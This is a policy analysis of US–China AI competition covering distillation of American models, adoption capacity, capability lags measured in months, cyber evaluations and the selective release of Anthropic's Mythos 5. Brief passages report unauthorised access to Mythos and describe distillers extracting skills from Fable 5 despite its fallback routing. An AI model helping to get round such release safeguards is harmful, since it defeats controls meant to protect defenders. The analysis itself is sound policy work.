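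It is also unclear how much one factory's data would help another. A model that has learned to spot scratches on one company's phone cases may need new examples for another company's engine parts, and companies may not want to share their records. Luong quotes Tang Jie of Z.AI, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Luong adds that strict rules on personal data limit sharing between large apps and other developers, and concedes that Chinese open-weight models, though popular, had not yet clearly gained a larger share of the market for finished products such as chatbots.

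The process Luong describes would give China an advantage that comes from its factories rather than from copying. Foreign manufacturers can download the same models, and some already do. Siemens trains specialised industrial models using Chinese open-source AI, and its chief executive, Roland Busch, sees "no disadvantages" in doing so, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

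### Models in place of engineers

A capable model could do more for adoption than a cheap one if it replaced some of the engineers whom adopting companies struggle to hire. Much of their work is programming, such as moving records between two databases, cleaning up inconsistent data or building a screen on which a factory worker can read a model's warning. According to Anthropic, programming is also among the skills that Chinese companies most wanted from Claude. To the extent that a student model learns to do this work, it can substitute for part of adoption capacity.

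Chinese policy is already moving in this direction. The January guidance recommends low-code components, which let people assemble software with little programming. In July, Shanghai's economy and information commission encouraged data platforms to offer manufacturers free trials of tools that help process data and create simple agents, work that might otherwise require an engineer from an AI company to visit the factory.

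But the same commission also offers up to 20 million yuan for projects that include working out how to collect and organise veteran workers' experience. A model can write a program that predicts when a furnace needs repair, but it may lack details that nobody has recorded, such as that one furnace has always run hot or that the night shift ignores a certain alarm. Training a model on American models' answers would not give it this tacit knowledge.

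Other obstacles to adoption don't come from a lack of knowledge. Suppose a hospital needs ten months to introduce a system that drafts discharge letters, four for programming and six for safety checks, staff training and agreeing who signs the letters. A model that did all the programming instantly would still leave six months of work. The hospital could shorten those six months by changing its procedures, but only if its managers had the authority to do so.

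American companies can also use models to replace scarce engineers, and they have legal access to the best models. If the American models are better at this work, the United States saves more effort than China does, and copying only reduces China's disadvantage. Saving that effort may still matter more to China if its companies have fewer engineers to spare, as Ding's count of universities suggests.

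Nobody has measured how much engineering work models already save in AI adoption. The Chinese government is still training people. Its January guidance asks universities to develop courses for people who understand both AI and manufacturing, and in April the education ministry adopted a separate plan for AI in education. This is weak evidence that models cannot do this engineering work, because education policy changes slowly and ministries may not have caught up with what recent models can do.

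People still have to do most of the organising when a company adopts AI. If future models could redesign a company's work and persuade its staff to accept the change, adoption would depend more on model capability. The country with the best models would then find adoption easier, which would strengthen Anthropic's case for ranking intelligence first. A rival that copied those models would also gain more than it does now.

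### Chinese models in American companies

American companies use Chinese models on a considerable scale. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of three such companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the programming tool Cursor). They concluded that American businesses were choosing Chinese open-weight models because the models were inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

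Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. In an April letter to the company, the two committees quoted its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that Airbnb preferred Qwen to American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap".

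Anysphere built Composer 2, its main model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base. Anthropic and the US agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling American models. If they are right, some skills may have passed from an American laboratory to a Chinese one through copied answers, and then back to an American company through a model that anyone could download.

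Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so sales figures would not include their use of Chinese models. Downloads give a rough idea of total use. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). However, the site serves users worldwide, and a download may lead only to an experiment. Luong notes that the widely repeated claim that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models comes from one investor's rough estimate.

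DoorDash's evidence is the most useful for judging how much of adoption comes with a model. The company told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. Replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

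The model was free in every case, but the company's own engineers had fitted it to the system around it, and redoing that work for another model would take up to six months. A company without such engineers could download the same 25 model families and get very little from them. Free models therefore most help companies that are already good at adoption, and if Ding is right about the two countries, more of those companies are American than Chinese.

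The chairmen see the American use of these models mainly as a danger. They compare the models with the telecommunications equipment that small American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment. They add that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere's case supports this point. DoorDash's answers suggest that removing a model would often be much easier than removing the equipment was, at least where a company knows which model it is using.

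Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to start an American programme for open-weight models. If the government restricted Chinese models before American companies had a good substitute at a similar price, some companies would pay more for AI or use less of it. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking the chairmen reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

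Low prices may not last. The chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, also says it is uncertain whether their makers can turn wide use into a lasting business. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American companies could keep running the versions they had already downloaded but would need another supplier for newer models.

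## When a lead of a few months matters

DeepSeek's researchers measure the American lead in months, whereas Ding expects the effects of a new technology to take decades. Both can be right, because a follower may match a model within months while its economy takes decades to reorganise around what such models can do. Copying saves the follower some of those months, and their value depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up.

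### From index points to months

Suppose the best American models improve at a steady rate g, and Chinese models reach each level after a lag of L months. The gap in capability on any given day is then

gap = g × L

Copying shortens L, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead, because nobody can copy an answer that no model can give yet. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory needs its own methods to overtake the leader, but catching up first makes overtaking easier. Kimi K3 did pass the American models in one area. It ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Moonshot probably added something of its own there, however much it had learned from American models.

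When the frontier advances faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. A follower five months behind would trail by 2.5 points at the earlier rate and by almost 6 at the later one.

The same index gives a rough value for the lag. In January 2025 the best American model was still OpenAI's o1, which had come out on 17 December 2024 and scored 142.7. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and scored 162.5. The frontier therefore rose by 19.8 points in 17.7 months, or about 1.12 points a month. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which is 5.2 points below Fable 5:

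5.2 / 1.12 ≈ 4.6 months

Release dates provide a check on this figure. Laboratories release models at irregular intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three ways to handle this: counting from the leader's model with the next higher score, counting from the one with the next lower score, or fitting a smooth line. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came 4.4 months after the next higher model, GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), and 5.3 months after the next lower one, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February). Epoch AI's trend line reaches Kimi K3's score around 10 February, which makes the lag 5.1 months.

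The choice of method matters less than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. The score's 90 percent interval, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months on the trend line.

In April, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's scores support that estimate, but V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model at the time. Some reports later suggested that the American lead had suddenly vanished, including Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which contrasted Kimi K3 with CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. The table counts each lag from the first American model with at least the same score.

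| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

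The best Chinese models were already about five months behind in the spring, so Kimi K3 shortened the lag by a few weeks at most. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The table also shows each lag at its shortest, because the lag then grows by a month every month until the next good Chinese release.

Points can be converted to months only roughly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a new frontier model can add several points to the gap overnight. Epoch AI also says that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that AI could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. By that rule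 of thumb, Fable 5 could handle tasks about twice as long as Kimi K3 could.

If DeepSeek's researchers are right that the lag could grow to nine months without distillation, the gap would grow to about 10 points. The leading models would then be able to complete tasks about four times as long as those the trailing models can complete.

### What Mythos Preview could do first

Individual skills can improve much more suddenly than an index of many tests. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best models at this succeeded on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack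 on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

On narrower tests of cyber skills, Chinese models were much closer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relays a British finding that two recent Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. These results are compatible with the July test, because if a skill appears at the frontier in April, a follower five months behind will probably still lack it in July.

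Anthropic bases its argument that months matter largely on such skills. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Once users have installed a fix, a rival whose model finds the same flaw five months later can't use it against them. A short lead can have a lasting benefit if defenders use the time well. Hospitals and small companies that take a year to update their software would benefit less.

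Anthropic also argues that when a model gets better at finding software flaws, choosing military targets or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability "in weeks, not years". In April, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a similarly urgent warning about AI capable of crippling governments and businesses, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to Axios.

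Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, doubts that armed forces adopt new models that fast. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that the US military can take over 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran because certification had not kept pace.

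These delays can cancel out a lead in models. If each side needs some time to put a new model into service, then

lead in service = L + (follower's delay − leader's delay)

Suppose China gets a model five months after the United States, and the US military needs 12 months to put it into service while the Chinese military needs six. The American lead in service would be 5 + (6 − 12) = −1 month, so China would field the model a month earlier. The six-month figure is invented. Graylin says Chinese agencies have far fewer testing delays but doesn't give a number.

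The length of the delay probably depends on the use. A drone swarm has to work with radios, weapons and trained crews, but an intelligence agency looking for flaws in foreign software can run a model on its own computers and check whether the attacks work. Anthropic's "weeks" is therefore more plausible for finding software flaws than for the other two examples.

Graylin also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, even though GPT-5.5 was open to anyone. He concludes that such advantages are "highly temporary". Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was certainly brief, since GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April. The American lead over China lasted longer, as Kimi K3's results in July show. But the public release of GPT-5.5 may have let Chinese laboratories copy these skills by training their models on its outputs, to the extent that its safeguards allowed.

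### AI that speeds up AI research

A five-month lead would matter far more if it grew by itself, as Anthropic expects it to once models do much of the research. Epoch AI thinks that having models do research could widen the capability gap even if the ratio between the two sides' computing power stayed the same.

Suppose two countries' models start 5 points apart and both improve by 14 points a year. AI assistance then raises the leader's rate by half, to 21 points a year, and the follower's by a quarter, to 17.5. The gap is 8.5 points after one year and 12 after two, and keeps growing.

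Copying counteracts this. If it held the lag at five months, the gap would stop growing at 21 × 5/12, or about 9 points, which is still wider than at the start. Distillation could therefore help a follower more when AI speeds up research than it does now, provided the leader keeps selling access to its best models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work. The figure measures who directs the work, not how fast it gets done.

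If a model did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude takes time too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

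*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Staff choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the most difficult ones, so these rates don't show how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI.

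Success also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. The agents needed more help with longer tasks. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue.

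Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives a reason to expect the acceleration to slow. As agents take over the easy tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the ones that are hard to automate, and those tasks could limit the overall pace. Computing power could also limit it.

Neither company's figures compare American research with Chinese research, but the steep rise at Anthropic suggests how much five months could matter. Kimi K3 matched American models from February or March 2026 on Epoch AI's index. If the share of research a model can lead depended only on its general capability, a laboratory using Kimi K3 in July would have been near the start of the rise from 1 to 26 percent while Anthropic was near the end. This comparison is loose because Anthropic's staff could use models before their release and had to learn how to work with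 them. Chinese laboratories may also have used American models for some of this work.

Anthropic has also described a future in which AI systems improve themselves without people. In that case, The Decoder reports, only computing power would limit the pace of progress. America's roughly sevenfold lead in chips would then largely determine how fast its lead in models grew. A laboratory with such a system might also see little reason to sell its best model's outputs.

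### Why an economy loses little by waiting

A few months matter much less for ordinary economic purposes. In Ding's theory, the gains from a general-purpose technology come as companies change how they work, as happened with electricity. A company that needs three years to reorganise its records and retrain its staff will lose little if the model it uses came out five months after an American one.

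Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to an economy's productivity growth. A country that starts five months late is about 0.4 percent poorer than it would have been. If it also adopts AI more effectively and gains 1.5 points a year, it catches up within a year and is nearly 5 percent ahead after ten. The real loss from a late start is probably smaller, because many companies would not have been ready to use the earlier model.

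Graylin applies similar reasoning to the competition between the two countries. He thinks it has no finish line, and that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them best. He puts the gap in models at only two to three months, which is less than the index suggests. He also believes that China is ahead in deployment, citing ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users. But that is a modest share of China's population, and Microsoft estimates that a much smaller share of people use AI in China than in the United States. His argument that deployment matters more does not depend on China being better at it.

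The calculation above assumes that a five-month lead always means a similar, modest difference in what models can do. If AI research sped up enough for five months to bring as much progress as two years do now, Chinese companies would be using much weaker models, and even slow adopters might notice the difference.

### Keeping the strongest models back

A laboratory can make copying harder by not selling its best model. Anthropic partly did this in June 2026, according to Zeeb's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. It released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

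The cost is that most companies at home have to wait as well. Suppose a laboratory keeps a new model to itself for h months, and a follower that depends on copying needs c months after the release to match it. The follower's lag behind the laboratory is

L = h + c

With h at 3 and c at 5, the lag grows from five months to eight. At 14 points a year, the gap between the American laboratory and its follower grows from about 6 points to 9. But ordinary American companies are using a three-month-old model, so their lead over Chinese companies is still c, or five months. If the follower also makes progress through its own research, as the Chinese laboratories do, it will need less than five months after the release to catch up, and the lead of ordinary American companies will shrink.

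Foreign customers are affected too. A bank in Brazil that can't get the best American model has to compare an older American model with Kimi K3. Axios says Kimi K3 costs 40 percent less, and customers can adapt it or run it on their own machines.

Selective release partly avoids this drawback, because the few people given access can be those who need it most urgently, such as the engineers who fix Firefox. But it is not perfectly secure. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos.

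The safeguards in Fable 5 offer another compromise. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, evaluated Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback. If requests for cyberattacks go to the older model, a distiller gets only that model's answers to them. Ordinary programming requests still go to Fable 5, since that is what customers pay for. Its answers can teach a student model much of the programming skill needed to find software flaws.

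Withholding a model does almost no harm to the laboratory's own research, because its staff can still use it. Delaying everyone else by months may be justified if Anthropic is right that the most capable models will decide the competition. But if Ding is right, the delay falls on the companies whose use of AI matters most, although a few months would do them little harm unless the laboratories also withheld every later model.
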